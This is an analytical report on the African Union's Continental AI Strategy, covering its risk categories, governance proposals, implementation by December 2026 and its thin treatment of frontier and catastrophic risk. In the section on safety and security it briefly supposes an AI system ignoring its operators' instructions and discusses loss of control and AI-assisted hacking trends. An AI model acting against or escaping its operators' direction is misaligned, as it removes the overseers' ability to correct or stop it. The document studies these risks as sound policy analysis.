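# How the African Union's Continental AI Strategy treats AI risk and safety

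## What the Strategy is and which risks it names

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), here called the Strategy, is the African Union's plan for how African governments should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI) between 2025 and 2030. The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 countries. Its secretariat, the AU Commission, wrote the Strategy with technical support from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The AU's Executive Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, usually foreign ministers, adopted it in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024.

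The Strategy began with a request from communications ministers, who met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, in October 2019. The Egyptian minister, Amr Talaat, called for an expert group to work out a common African approach, according to the African Union's report of the meeting. The African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019) then asked member states to form a working group on AI and to study a common stance, a training framework and a think tank. The group first met in Cairo that December, with a continental strategy already on its agenda, as the legal news service DataGuidance reported in *African Bodies*. The next formal step came in November 2023, when the ministers approved a conceptual framework. In February 2024 the Executive Council told the Commission to speed up. The Commission held online consultations in April and had a full text in May, the African Union's *Draft Continental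 Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). Ministers endorsed the Strategy in June, as We Are Tech Africa's *AU to evaluate AI strategy and digital compact in Accra* (2024) noted, and the Council followed in July.

The Strategy is not legally binding. The Council's resolution, in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), "endorses" it and asks member states to support its implementation. The same resolution, which covers the reports of several ministerial committees, opens with a proviso that it "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". The vote therefore created no budget line, new office or duty that a court could enforce. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts the Strategy with the European Union's AI Act, which is law. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa* (2026), a report from a law and technology centre at Strathmore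 University in Nairobi, treats the Strategy as "soft law", a text without legal force that can still set the agenda for later legislation, coordinate governments and make certain norms respectable. Whether it does so depends on what member states write into their own laws.

The Strategy has fifteen action areas:

- AI governance and regulation
- adoption in the public sector
- adoption in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education
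- adoption by private firms
- start-ups
- datasets and computing infrastructure
- information integrity and media literacy
- skills
- research
- ethical principles
- technical standards for safety and security
- investment
- regional cooperation
- participation in global AI governance
- partnerships with the rest of the world

Four of the Strategy's action areas seem to be mainly about risk: governance, information integrity, ethics and technical standards. Most of the others promote wider and faster use of AI. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions, drafting national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, which includes the core projects, starts in 2028.

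### The four groups of risk

Section 1.4.2 of the Strategy lists the main risks of AI "in African contexts" as ten short entries under four headings. Each entry describes a harm and usually hints at how it comes about.

The environmental heading has one entry, which names three harms. Training and running AI systems uses a great deal of energy, which adds to carbon dioxide emissions. Data centres need fresh water for cooling, and some regions are already short of it. The spread of AI hardware also creates electronic waste. By the Commission's figures, Africa had 1.8 per cent of the world's 5,364 larger data centres in 2023, or about 97, so much of the cooling water for the models Africans use presumably comes from elsewhere. The Commission wants many more data centres on the continent, which would make the local water problem worse. This is one reason it asks for "green" ones.

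The Strategy classes bias and privacy as "system-level risks", which arise from the way a particular system works. It attributes bias to skewed training data, designers' prejudices, and settings that already discriminate. Even a system with good data can deepen an inequality if officials use it in an unfair procedure. AI systems also threaten privacy because they collect and process personal data in bulk, which can lead to breaches and unauthorised use. The Commission singles out children as existing victims of cybercrime and women and girls as targets of scams.

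The structural risks concern what happens to a society as AI spreads through it, whether or not any one system malfunctions. There are four:

- **Gender inequality.** Women already have less access to digital tools, so AI may cost them job opportunities and reinforce existing discrimination.
- **Job displacement.** Automation may remove work in exposed industries and so raise unemployment and income inequality.
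- **The AI divide.** This is unequal access to AI, and to the data, computing power and skills behind it. It may leave unconnected people further behind and make African economies less competitive.
- **Intellectual property.** Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, may appropriate other people's digital material.

CIPIT explains how the risk to intellectual property arises. Developers train models on large collections of scraped text and images, much of it under copyright, and the law has not settled whether they need a licence. CIPIT criticises African AI strategies in general for recognising intellectual property as important but rarely engaging with such questions.

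"Risks to African values" is the most distinctive heading. Its first entry is social cohesion, which AI-generated misinformation, disinformation and hate speech may damage. Its second is democracy and human rights. Technologies from outside Africa may give outsiders influence that undermines national sovereignty, pan-African values and civil liberties; people may use AI to manipulate elections; and AI makes the unlawful surveillance of citizens easier. The word "unlawful" leaves out surveillance that a repressive law permits.

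The third entry covers two risks to indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage. AI systems may take this knowledge and misrepresent it, or they may contain so little of it that the communities who hold it are overlooked. Elsewhere in the Strategy, the Commission counts it as an advantage that Africa has digitised little of its heritage so far, because this leaves it "less vulnerable to AI misuse". But models will represent undigitised heritage badly, so leaving it undigitised to prevent the first harm makes the second more likely. The Commission does not say how a government should choose.

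The four headings hardly changed between the May 2024 draft and the final July text, but some of the wording did. The draft described AI from abroad as a threat to "democratic sovereignty". The final text changed this to "national sovereignty", which an undemocratic government can also have. In the entry on the AI divide, "already unconnected people" replaced "marginalised groups", and the executive summary lost one mention of racial stereotypes and one of ethnic minorities. No public explanation accompanies these edits. Together, they shift the emphasis slightly from groups whom their own states may treat badly to Africa's position against the outside world.

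### Imported systems and the harm of exclusion

Two ideas connect the risks on this list. The first is that Africa imports most of its AI, along with its faults. The Commission argues that training data usually come from developed countries and that the teams building the systems lack diversity, so applications from other regions are likely to fit African culture and infrastructure poorly. It adds that English-language generative models reflect the worldview of advanced countries and so threaten Africa's languages and cultural systems. The problem is also partly one of ownership, because a handful of companies hold most of the data about the African population.

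The other idea is that going without AI is itself a harm. The Commission introduces the whole effort in the context of worry about the AI divide, and it estimates how much money Africa could miss out on. It takes a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, assumes that Africa captures 5 per cent of that, and arrives at $110 billion to $220 billion a year. The 5 per cent is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that the Commission would regard a policy as a failure if it protected Africans from AI by denying them access to it.

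An example shows how the two ideas interact. Suppose a ministry uses a chatbot to answer questions sent to its social grants office, a use close to those the Strategy recommends for public services. A foreign company trained the model mainly on English text, but most applicants write in Hausa. The chatbot wrongly answers 2 per cent of questions in English and 10 per cent of questions in Hausa (these rates are invented for illustration).

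The company tests the chatbot on a sample that is 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Hausa, and reports an average error rate of 3.6 per cent. At the grants office, 80 per cent of applicants write in Hausa, and the same chatbot is wrong 8.4 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 applicants, 840 get a wrong answer, and 800 of those wrote in Hausa. The higher error rate in Hausa comes from the training data, and the company's average hid it because the test sample was mostly English.

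A chatbot can also pick up values from its training data. If most of that data reflects the assumption that a household is two parents and their children, the chatbot may mishandle an applicant who also supports a brother's family, even when it interprets every word correctly.

Now suppose the ministry notices the errors and switches the chatbot off for Hausa. The 800 wrong answers disappear. But the 2,000 applicants who write in English, who have probably had more schooling, keep the quick service, while the other 8,000 go back to the queue. This removes the bias but widens the AI divide. Only a chatbot that works well in Hausa avoids both harms, and building one takes Hausa text, computing power and people with the right skills.

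*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a study for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, examines 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Drawing on these, it reports that 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, against a world average of 67 per cent, and that about 590 million people have no electricity. People who are offline produce little text for training models, so low internet use adds to the shortage of data in African languages. For some years at least, most African governments will therefore be choosing among imported systems. In Turobov's reading, the AU is well aware of these shortages and treats them as a reason to act early.

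How much the language problem matters depends on the size of the performance gap, which will differ between languages and may narrow as models improve. The Strategy gives no error rate for any African language, so readers cannot judge how serious the failures of a chatbot like the one above would be. The Commission's own entry on bias also points to a limit of the argument about imported data, since local data are not necessarily fair. A diagnostic tool trained only on data from Lagos hospitals might still serve a village in northern Nigeria badly. Replacing foreign systems with domestic ones removes one source of error but does not correct designers' prejudices or unfair procedures.

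### Jobs, and the missing weights

The thin evidence is most obvious in the entry on job displacement, which names no industry and gives no numbers or dates. Later in the Strategy, the Commission concedes that the effects of AI on employment are "not well understood in the African context" and asks for research on them.

The AU's documents do give figures for Africa's existing job shortage. Turobov quotes one from 2020 that puts the number of new jobs at about 3.1 million a year and the number of young people looking for work at 10 to 12 million, which leaves a shortfall of roughly 7 to 9 million jobs every year. His study is a reading of policy texts, so it cannot show how AI affects employment. The figures also predate the current generation of AI systems, but they give a sense of scale. If AI cut the number of new jobs by 5 per cent (a figure chosen only for illustration), Africa would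 lose about 155,000 of them a year, equal to around 2 per cent of the existing shortfall.

This makes the Commission's preference for growth easier to understand, because a technology that created work would do more good than displacement on the same scale would do harm. It also suggests that displacement may be the wrong thing to measure. In a labour market with so few formal jobs, the larger loss could be the entry-level posts that employers never create, which a count of dismissals would not include.

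The Strategy also does not rank the risks it lists in section 1.4.2 or say how likely or severe any of them is. It lists electronic waste alongside the manipulation of elections as if they were the same sort of problem. The list would not help a minister with money for only one programme this year decide which to fund.

Section 1.4.2 lists risks without ranking them. This is defensible, because the 55 member states differ so much that a single continental ranking would be wrong nearly everywhere. Water for cooling, for example, is a serious concern in a dry country trying to attract data centres but hardly one in a wet country that has none. The Commission also asks for African-led research into short-, medium- and long-term risks, which would be the natural place for estimates. But the section could still have offered a method, such as a few questions to help each government make its own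 ranking.

The Strategy gives figures for the benefits of AI but not for the risks, and not all of those figures are reliable. It cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6%" of the continent's GDP. A few pages later it puts the combined GDP of the African free trade area at about $3.4 trillion. $1.5 trillion is 44 per cent of that, and would be 6 per cent only if Africa's GDP were $25 trillion.

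None of the ten entries in section 1.4.2 describes catastrophic risk, existential risk or loss of control, which take up much of the wider debate on AI safety. That debate centres on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Catastrophic risk is the risk of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is one way either kind of disaster could happen. The Strategy comes closest to listing large-scale dangers in a separate passage on safety and security, which covers cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure and military systems.

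## The ethics and governance proposals, and what has been done

The AU Commission's response to these risks starts from eight guiding principles. Most of them, such as inclusion, transparency and cooperation, could appear in almost any government's AI document. The human rights principle is more distinctive. It is based first on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, and then on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Charter protects peoples as well as individuals, which could matter when a company takes a community's knowledge and no single person can show a loss. The Commission also wants AI to always uphold human dignity, and it rules out discrimination on many grounds, including ethnic origin, disability, pregnancy and political opinion.

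The "Local First" principle asks developers to prioritize African problems such as food security and health care, rely on local talent and respect local customs. CIPIT's *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy* welcomes it as a way to move control over AI into Africa, in a field where policy often reflects Western interests. But CIPIT sees the principle's flexibility as both a strength and a weakness, and asks for specific guidelines for every stage of a system's life, without which a developer could call almost any product local.

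The Commission mentions Ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person's humanity depends on their ties to others, under ethics as an example of African values, but it is not one of the eight principles. The Commission explains it as respect for "collective community over individuality", and CIPIT wants national strategies to reflect such communal values. Neither turns Ubuntu into a rule, and it could support quite different ones. A village might cite it to demand a say before a company trains a model on its stories, while a government might cite it to override a dissident's privacy. The dissident could appeal to the Universal Declaration, which expressly protects privacy, unlike the African Charter. The Commission does not say how to weigh Ubuntu against such a right.

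### Existing laws first

The Commission wants governments to start by fully enforcing the laws they already have and amending them where they don't cover harms from AI. It lists nine kinds of law, including data protection, consumer protection, competition and whistleblowing laws. Governments should then look for gaps, such as in the laws on gig workers' rights or the approval of AI as a medical device. After that, they should write national AI strategies with open public consultation, followed by impact assessments and independent review. The Commission also wants research throughout, partly to find out whether the governance tools work.

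This order is practical because a data protection authority already has staff and legal powers, while a new AI regulator could take years to set up. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum (a data protection think tank), notes that some African laws already restrict automated processing of personal data that has legal or similarly serious effects. It adds that the authorities in Senegal and Morocco have taken action against facial recognition. Akana and King'ori found few other cases that concern AI, so it is still unclear how far the older laws will apply to it.

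### How the instruments would work

The social grants chatbot from the previous section shows how the Commission's main instruments could work together. The company had tested it mostly in English, but most applicants wrote in Hausa.

A procurement standard, which sets conditions for what public bodies may buy, could oblige the company to report errors by language. The ministry would then see the high Hausa error rate before signing. An impact assessment before launch would identify who might lose a grant because of a wrong answer, and a second one after launch would measure what had happened. The ministry could also try the chatbot in a regulatory sandbox, a closely monitored trial under relaxed rules, limited in area or time. Bounty contests would pay members of the public who found biases. In red-teaming, testers would try to make the chatbot fail.

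Once the chatbot was running, a public register would list it, the groups it might affect, any incidents and how to complain. An independent national body would enforce standards and offer redress, so an applicant the chatbot had wrongly turned away could have her case reopened. CIPIT particularly values the registers because corruption and mismanagement have damaged trust in African governments, and digital services could entrench both problems.

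These are sensible tools, but the Commission leaves others to decide most of the details. The oversight bodies are to enforce standards "as they emerge", so they will have little to do until those standards are written. The Commission does not say whether the registers cover private systems or only public ones. It asks for fair procurement rules in one chapter and "innovation-friendly" procurement in another, and ministries under time pressure may prefer the second.

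Edits between May and July also weakened some of the tools. The public-sector chapter of the African Union's draft included an action for governments to enforce transparency and accountability in AI decision-making, but the final chapter omits it. The draft also aimed impact assessments at "marginalised, vulnerable or underserved populations". The final text omits this phrase but still refers to "these groups", so it is no longer clear whom the assessments must cover.

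### The AI Ethics Board

The Commission proposes a regional, independent AI Ethics Board to review applications from AI research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with the potential to significantly affect African societies. The strategy describes this board, the most ambitious new institution it proposes, in a single sentence that is identical in the draft and the final text.

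The Ethics Board's review resembles that of medical research ethics committees, to which scientists submit their plans before enrolling patients. Early review helps because a design is easier to change before anyone has built it. But medical committees have force because laws, funders or journals block researchers who skip them. The Commission names no similar way to enforce the Ethics Board's review.

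A group in Nairobi that wants to train a language model in Swahili, for example, would first have to work out whether the board covers its project. "Large-scale" could refer to computing power, data, budget or the number of users, and the Commission gives no threshold for any of them. A model that needs little computing power could still reach ten million people through a mobile phone company. An existing design trained on a new language may or may not count as "novel". To judge whether the impact will be significant, the group would need to know much of what the review is supposed to find out.

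Even if the group decides that the board covers it, the group has no duty to apply. The Executive Council's resolution cannot create one, because it carries a proviso against legal implications. If the group does apply, the board "reviews" the application, but the Commission does not say whether the board could refuse it, attach conditions, or later check that the group had met them.

The largest gap is in the coverage of foreign developers. The phrase "AI research groups" has no geographical limit, but the AU has no authority over a company that trains a model in California. A company selling a finished product might not consider itself a research group. A board that relied on voluntary applications would probably see mostly African applicants. The Nairobi group could be waiting for an opinion while a foreign competitor launched a Swahili chatbot, which would be the opposite of Local First.

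Member states could close part of this gap. They cannot control training abroad, but they could require the board's opinion before a ministry bought a large system or a company sold one in their markets. The Commission has a weaker option. It hopes to create a regional fund for responsible AI and could make a favourable review a condition of a grant, though this would give well-funded foreign companies no reason to apply. The Commission planned to create a separate AI Advisory Board in 2025 or 2026, but its timetable does not mention the Ethics Board.

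### Where the remedies are thin

The table matches the main risks in section 1.4.2 with the remedies proposed elsewhere in the Strategy.

| Risk | Main remedy | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, water and electronic waste | Green data centres, renewable power | No limits; no action on cooling water or waste |
| Bias | Local data, impact assessments, bounties | No required tests or acceptable error rates |
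| Privacy | Data protection laws, privacy by design | Depends on each country's law and regulator |
| Gender inequality | Training and support for women, impact assessments | Final text lacks the draft's call to correct stereotypes in AI systems |
| Job displacement | Research, retraining, national labour policies | No income support for people who lose work |
| AI divide | Infrastructure, skills, African-language technology | Depends on money not yet raised |
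| Intellectual property | Amended and harmonised laws | No position on training with copyrighted work |
| Misinformation and election manipulation | Media literacy, laws on digital platforms | Much of the work falls on users |
| Surveillance | General laws and oversight bodies | Final text lacks the draft's specific recommendation |
| Misuse of indigenous knowledge | Policies to preserve heritage and languages | No rule on consent or payment |

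National governments could fill most of the strategy's gaps. The gap on surveillance is different because the Commission drafted a remedy and then removed it. In the draft, the Commission asked governments to "put in place effective regulatory systems for AI-based surveillance technologies", particularly technologies that hamper groups defending other people's rights. In the final text, it replaced this recommendation with one on child online safety and AI skills for law enforcement. The two do not conflict, so the Commission could have kept both.

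The final text still names surveillance as a risk in the executive summary, the risk list and the safety chapter. It also promotes AI for policing and crime prevention, which can easily involve surveillance. Support for such uses extends beyond governments, since CIPIT itself suggests that predictive analytics could help police prevent crime. This wider support makes a specific rule more useful, because the same cameras and software can serve both crime prevention and surveillance.

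The AU gave no public reason for the deletion. The editors may have thought that data protection law covered the matter, or governments may have objected to a recommendation aimed at their own security services. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, but the second is a little more plausible because other edits shifted attention from vulnerable groups to national sovereignty.

Other AU texts still offer some protection. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues that the Strategy should be read together with these texts, including the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data and a declaration on freedom of expression. They help only where they bind the police and intelligence services in practice. The deleted recommendation would not have bound anyone either, but campaigners could have quoted it to any of the 55 governments as something its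 own ministers had endorsed.

The environmental remedy is to build "green" data centres, but building as many as the Commission wants could still greatly increase total electricity use. The Commission estimates that only about 10 per cent of Africa's demand for data centres is being met, and it wants to close the gap. If today's centres use 100 units of electricity, meeting all the demand at the same efficiency would take 1,000 units. If every new centre used 30 per cent less electricity for the same work (a figure chosen for illustration), the total would still be 730.

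Higher consumption need not mean higher emissions if the power is renewable, and the Commission does ask for efforts to explore renewable sources. Some of the new centres would also replace computing now done abroad, so part of the increase would be a change of location. But neither point reduces the demand on local water, and some cooling methods save electricity by evaporating more water. The Commission refers to environmental, sustainability and governance guidelines without saying which ones or setting a limit. It also wants internet-connected sensors and devices to become widely available, but proposes nothing for dealing with them once they are discarded. A cap on water use in dry regions and a duty on importers to take back old equipment would have been obvious first steps.

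### What published analyses praise and fault

Many readers welcomed the Strategy when it appeared. *Beyond the good and bad*, by the Ugandan civic technology group Pollicy, notes considerable applause for its timing. *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), by the Global Center on AI Governance, praises the Strategy's "distinctly rights-driven" approach, but two of the center's staff helped draft the Strategy, so this is partly self-assessment. The center still finds critical gaps in data governance and international partnerships. Akana and King'ori think the Strategy's structured approach could help the many countries without a comprehensive AI policy. They worry most about fragmentation, where neighbouring countries have different privacy procedures, safeguards and transparency rules.

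CIPIT partly blames the AU for the risk of fragmentation. The AU's development agency had already produced a white paper and a roadmap on AI, and governments may pick different priorities from those two documents and the Strategy, or copy European rules instead. CIPIT also doubts that partnerships with richer countries and companies will be equal, and says the drafting process did not adequately consider the most vulnerable users.

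The consultation gives that last complaint some support. Shilongo, writing with Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, reports that the online sessions ran for six days in April 2024, at short notice, and that the comment form closed a day later. On 22 July, about 45 organisations and individuals sent an open letter asking for full participation when heads of state met to adopt the Strategy, but the Executive Council had adopted it three days earlier. Some signatories asked the organisers for a copy of the adopted text. The AU had not replied when Shilongo and her co-authors wrote their account.

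The Commission can answer much of the criticism by pointing out that member states make the laws. These states differ widely in electricity supply, skills and existing legislation, so detailed continental rules would suit few of them. The Commission gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the Strategy and promises support that fits each country. Binding rules would also have been slow to take effect. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, when the fifteenth state ratified it. The Bennett School (2025) in Cambridge adds that frameworks and declarations can help to raise money and create institutions.

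This is a good answer to the complaint that the Strategy is vague about national law. It does not justify the vagueness about the Ethics Board, a regional body whose powers and procedures the Commission could have sketched itself. It also does not explain the deletion of the surveillance recommendation, which governments could have adapted like any other. A longer consultation would not have required new legal powers either.

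### What existed by December 2026

The first phase of the Strategy ends this month. A body or law marked "not found" in the table may exist, but this is unconfirmed.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | Announced; text not found |
| AI Advisory Board | Not found |
| AI Ethics Board | Not found |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Not found |
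| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Not found |
| Expert group on peace and security | Created, as the AU Advisory Group on AI |
| New national strategies | In progress, for example in Gabon |
| New national AI laws | Not found |

The evidence for the plan is an AU statement reproduced in the EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*. In it, the AU says it is already supporting member states through a "five-year Implementation Plan", including with their national strategies. Without the plan's text, nobody outside the AU can check whether it gives the Ethics Board a budget or a date.

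The AU has moved furthest on peace and security. The African Union Peace and Security Council (2024), the body responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024. It called for an advisory group, as the Commission's chairperson recalled in a statement published by the African Union (2025). The meeting took place five weeks before the Strategy was adopted, so the group did not result from the adopted text, although the May draft had already proposed something similar. The group has nine members, according to Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability*.

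According to the African Union's repository entry *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group has a renewable four-year term and must report every six months. Its subjects include early warning of conflict, cybersecurity, misinformation and the ethics of military AI. This overlaps with the work planned for the Advisory Board, but the board was also supposed to help governments with AI regulation in general, and the group is part of a security body.

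The group's chairperson, Samson Itodo, briefed the African Union Peace and Security Council at a ministerial meeting on 16 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the outcome. In the communiqué, the Council reaffirmed Africa's "sovereign right" to use AI for peace, security and development (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2026). Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* reports that the Council also called for adaptable AI rules or charters in line with the laws of war and "meaningful human control", the principle that people must stay in charge of decisions to use force. Those rules have yet to be written. The AU has also named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*. This gives the subject a senior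 political sponsor but does not create any safeguards.

The security work probably went faster because the Council already had a secretariat that could serve a new group. An Ethics Board would need its own staff and money, and the resolution that endorsed the Strategy provided neither.

Qubit Hub's policy brief *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* also describes a separate Africa AI Council, a regional multi-stakeholder body that it dates to 2024–2025. This report does not treat the council as the Advisory Board, because one brief is not enough to show that the council has an AU mandate.

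National governments matter more than any of these bodies, because only they can make the rules binding. The Commission counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024, and Akana and King'ori added Nigeria soon afterwards. Gabon is among the countries now following, and officials and development partners had reviewed its draft strategy by the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). Even when Gabon adopts the strategy, an applicant with a complaint about a government chatbot will need a law that gives her a right to redress and an office that can act on her complaint.

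## How far the Strategy engages with frontier and catastrophic risk

In section 2.4.4.2 of the Strategy, on AI safety and security, the Commission calls a system "safe and secure" if unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into it, it does not leak data, and its operators quickly find, isolate and repair any breach. These are the aims of ordinary cybersecurity. In AI research, safety usually has a wider meaning. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) defines safety as the prevention of any unintended harm from AI, and security as protection against malicious interference. Under these definitions, the Commission's description of a "safe and secure" system covers only security.

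A chatbot could give a customer with a valid account usable instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium and still meet the Commission's definition, because nobody has broken in and no data have leaked. A system that ignored its operators' instructions could meet it too. The Commission also covers harms that involve no break-in, such as disinformation, hate speech and gender-based violence, and asks for continual assessment of the risks. But these are mostly harms that people do with AI, and Section 2.4.4.2 contains nothing on loss of control.

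### The list from Annex B

The Commission took its list of threats from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, an October 2023 assessment that accompanied a discussion paper on frontier AI. The table compares the two.

| Annex B | The Strategy's list |
|---|---|
| Digital: cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | Same, plus gender-based violence and illegal surveillance |
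| Political and social: synthetic media that erode democratic engagement and trust in government | Same |
| Physical: AI in physical systems, including critical infrastructure | Same, plus military systems |
| Help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Absent |
| Attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting their training data | Absent |
| Reliance on fragile supply chains that a few firms control | Absent |
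| Ratings of likelihood | Absent |

The additions fit the Commission's concerns about women and about state power. The source does not support the addition on military systems, because the UK government excluded military risks from its assessment.

The missing item on weapons matters most for catastrophic risk. British analysts wrote that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. They noted that such groups would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but that these barriers were falling. The Commission's three items follow the summary at the top of Annex B almost word for word, and the weapons item appears only further down, in the detailed findings. The drafters may therefore have left it out by accident, because they worked from the summary, and not because they judged biological weapons irrelevant to Africa.

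The Commission also left out the ratings, which could have given ministers a rough order of priority. The UK government judged digital threats the most likely and most damaging up to 2025, and expected political threats to become as significant.

The analysts looked no further ahead than 2025, when the Strategy's five-year timetable begins. They thought it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by then, which on their scale means a chance of 25 to 35 per cent. That forecast seems to have held, although models improved rapidly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete expert-level tasks.

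But it is a poor guide to the years after 2025. The institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months and had passed an hour by mid-2025. At that pace, the length would exceed four hours by December 2026.

Attackers are already using such systems. Karen Allen's *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic on misuse of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Criminals, state propaganda bodies and others had used the agents for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns, and the case studies included Kenya, Mali and Sudan. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, found AI involved in 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity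 Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Better reporting may explain part of that rise, and AI involvement can be as limited as a fake voice on the phone. Still, the Commission will need a newer threat assessment for its 2027 review.

### Weapons and escalation

The Commission covers military risks in one short passage. It names autonomous weapons, the wider weaponisation of AI, and the danger of escalation. In the escalation scenario, an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its readiness to fight, the other responds in kind, and each response seems to justify the next.

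Two neighbouring states might both use AI to interpret satellite images. If one state's system misclassifies a military exercise as preparations to invade, that state's army might move troops to the border. The other state's system would correctly report the movement, and that army might mobilise too. The second mobilisation would then be real evidence for the first system's prediction, even though the prediction was false when it was made.

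False alarms would be common even with a good system, because wars are rare. Say a neighbour prepares an attack in one week out of 1,000. The system catches 95 per cent of real preparations but also raises the alarm in 2 per cent of quiet weeks (these figures are invented). Only about one alarm in 22 would be real.

This is the closest the safety section comes to discussing an unintended catastrophe. The AU also wants to use the technology involved, since early warning of conflict is one of its new advisory group's subjects. But the Commission proposes only an expert group, training and more research. It could have asked, for example, that officers check the raw evidence behind an alarm before moving troops.

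Other AU documents are firmer. Turobov quotes one from 2024 saying that armed groups had "easily acquired" autonomous weapons, and another on the Somali jihadist group Al-Shabaab using drones to watch AU troops. He also reports that the AU has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The Strategy's safety section contains no such demand.

### Existential risk as a diplomatic task

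Existential risk comes up in the chapter on global AI governance, where the Commission recommends that it should itself coordinate and lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not say what these risks are, how likely they are or what position Africa should take.

The African Union's May draft assigned this task to a proposed African Alliance on AI, a political bloc of senior representatives from member states, regional economic communities and AU bodies. The Alliance would have led Africa's part in "decision-making" as well as in debates. The July text replaces it with a "high-level coordination mechanism" of similar membership under the Commission's oversight, and the recommendation no longer mentions decision-making. One advantage of the change is that the Commission already exists, while an alliance would have taken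 time to set up. But a bloc of governments would probably have carried more weight in negotiations than a secretariat.

The draft also had an annex that distinguished narrow AI, built for a specific task, from "strong" AI, which could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks but did not yet exist. In July, a survey of national AI strategies replaced the annex. The distinction was crude, since general-purpose chatbots fit neither category well, but it would have given diplomats a starting point for asking what kind of system could pose an existential risk.

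However, the African Union's July executive summary added a call for governments to regulate the safety and security challenges of "advanced and complex AI Systems". The Commission does not define that phrase, but a government could apply it to frontier AI.

### The case for putting present harms first

AI is already causing harm in Africa. Segun and colleagues describe how OpenAI closed the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Ghanaian fraudsters have used deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. In Zimbabwe and Uganda, activists fear that governments will use facial recognition against their opponents.

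The developers of frontier AI are outside Africa, which Segun and colleagues report has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. A regulator in Lusaka could spend its whole budget on the risk of losing control of AI without changing how any company in California trains a model. The same money could pay for staff to investigate scams or test a government chatbot in local languages, with results that people would notice within a year.

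Segun and colleagues worry that powerful states' focus on the technical side of AI safety may push its social and economic effects out of global governance, harming regions such as Africa. The Global Center on AI Governance's webinar summary, *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), likewise describes African AI safety as broader than fears of "superintelligence".

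These are good reasons to start with present harms. Rachel Adams, the second author of the *African Agenda*, also contributed to the Strategy. But the *African Agenda* includes existential risks in its definition of AI safety and calls for an African institute to test frontier models. It does not conclude that Africa should leave severe risks to others. Its argument supports the Commission's choice to put present harms first better than it supports the Strategy's near-silence on catastrophe.

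### The case that this is too little

Segun and colleagues sort Africa's AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, following the 2025 International AI Safety Report. They use the Global Index on Responsible AI to see what countries are doing. Of 41 African states in the index, 11 (26.8 per cent) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories: government frameworks, government actions and work by others, such as civil society.

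The index uses data collected between November 2021 and November 2023, so it shows where countries stood before the Strategy, not its effects. Its standard of evidence was also low. For example, part of Kenya's evidence is a passage in its digital plan that calls for a future AI plan.

Segun and colleagues want five things:

- AI policy based on human rights
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
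- early-warning systems for AI-generated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual AU forum on AI safety and security

The forum closely resembles the annual conference already in the Strategy. The institute would go further than the Commission's planned centre of excellence, because it would seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Even this agenda has little on loss of control in the usual sense. The section with that phrase in its title covers autonomous weapons, the hijacking of military technology and terrorists' use of AI.

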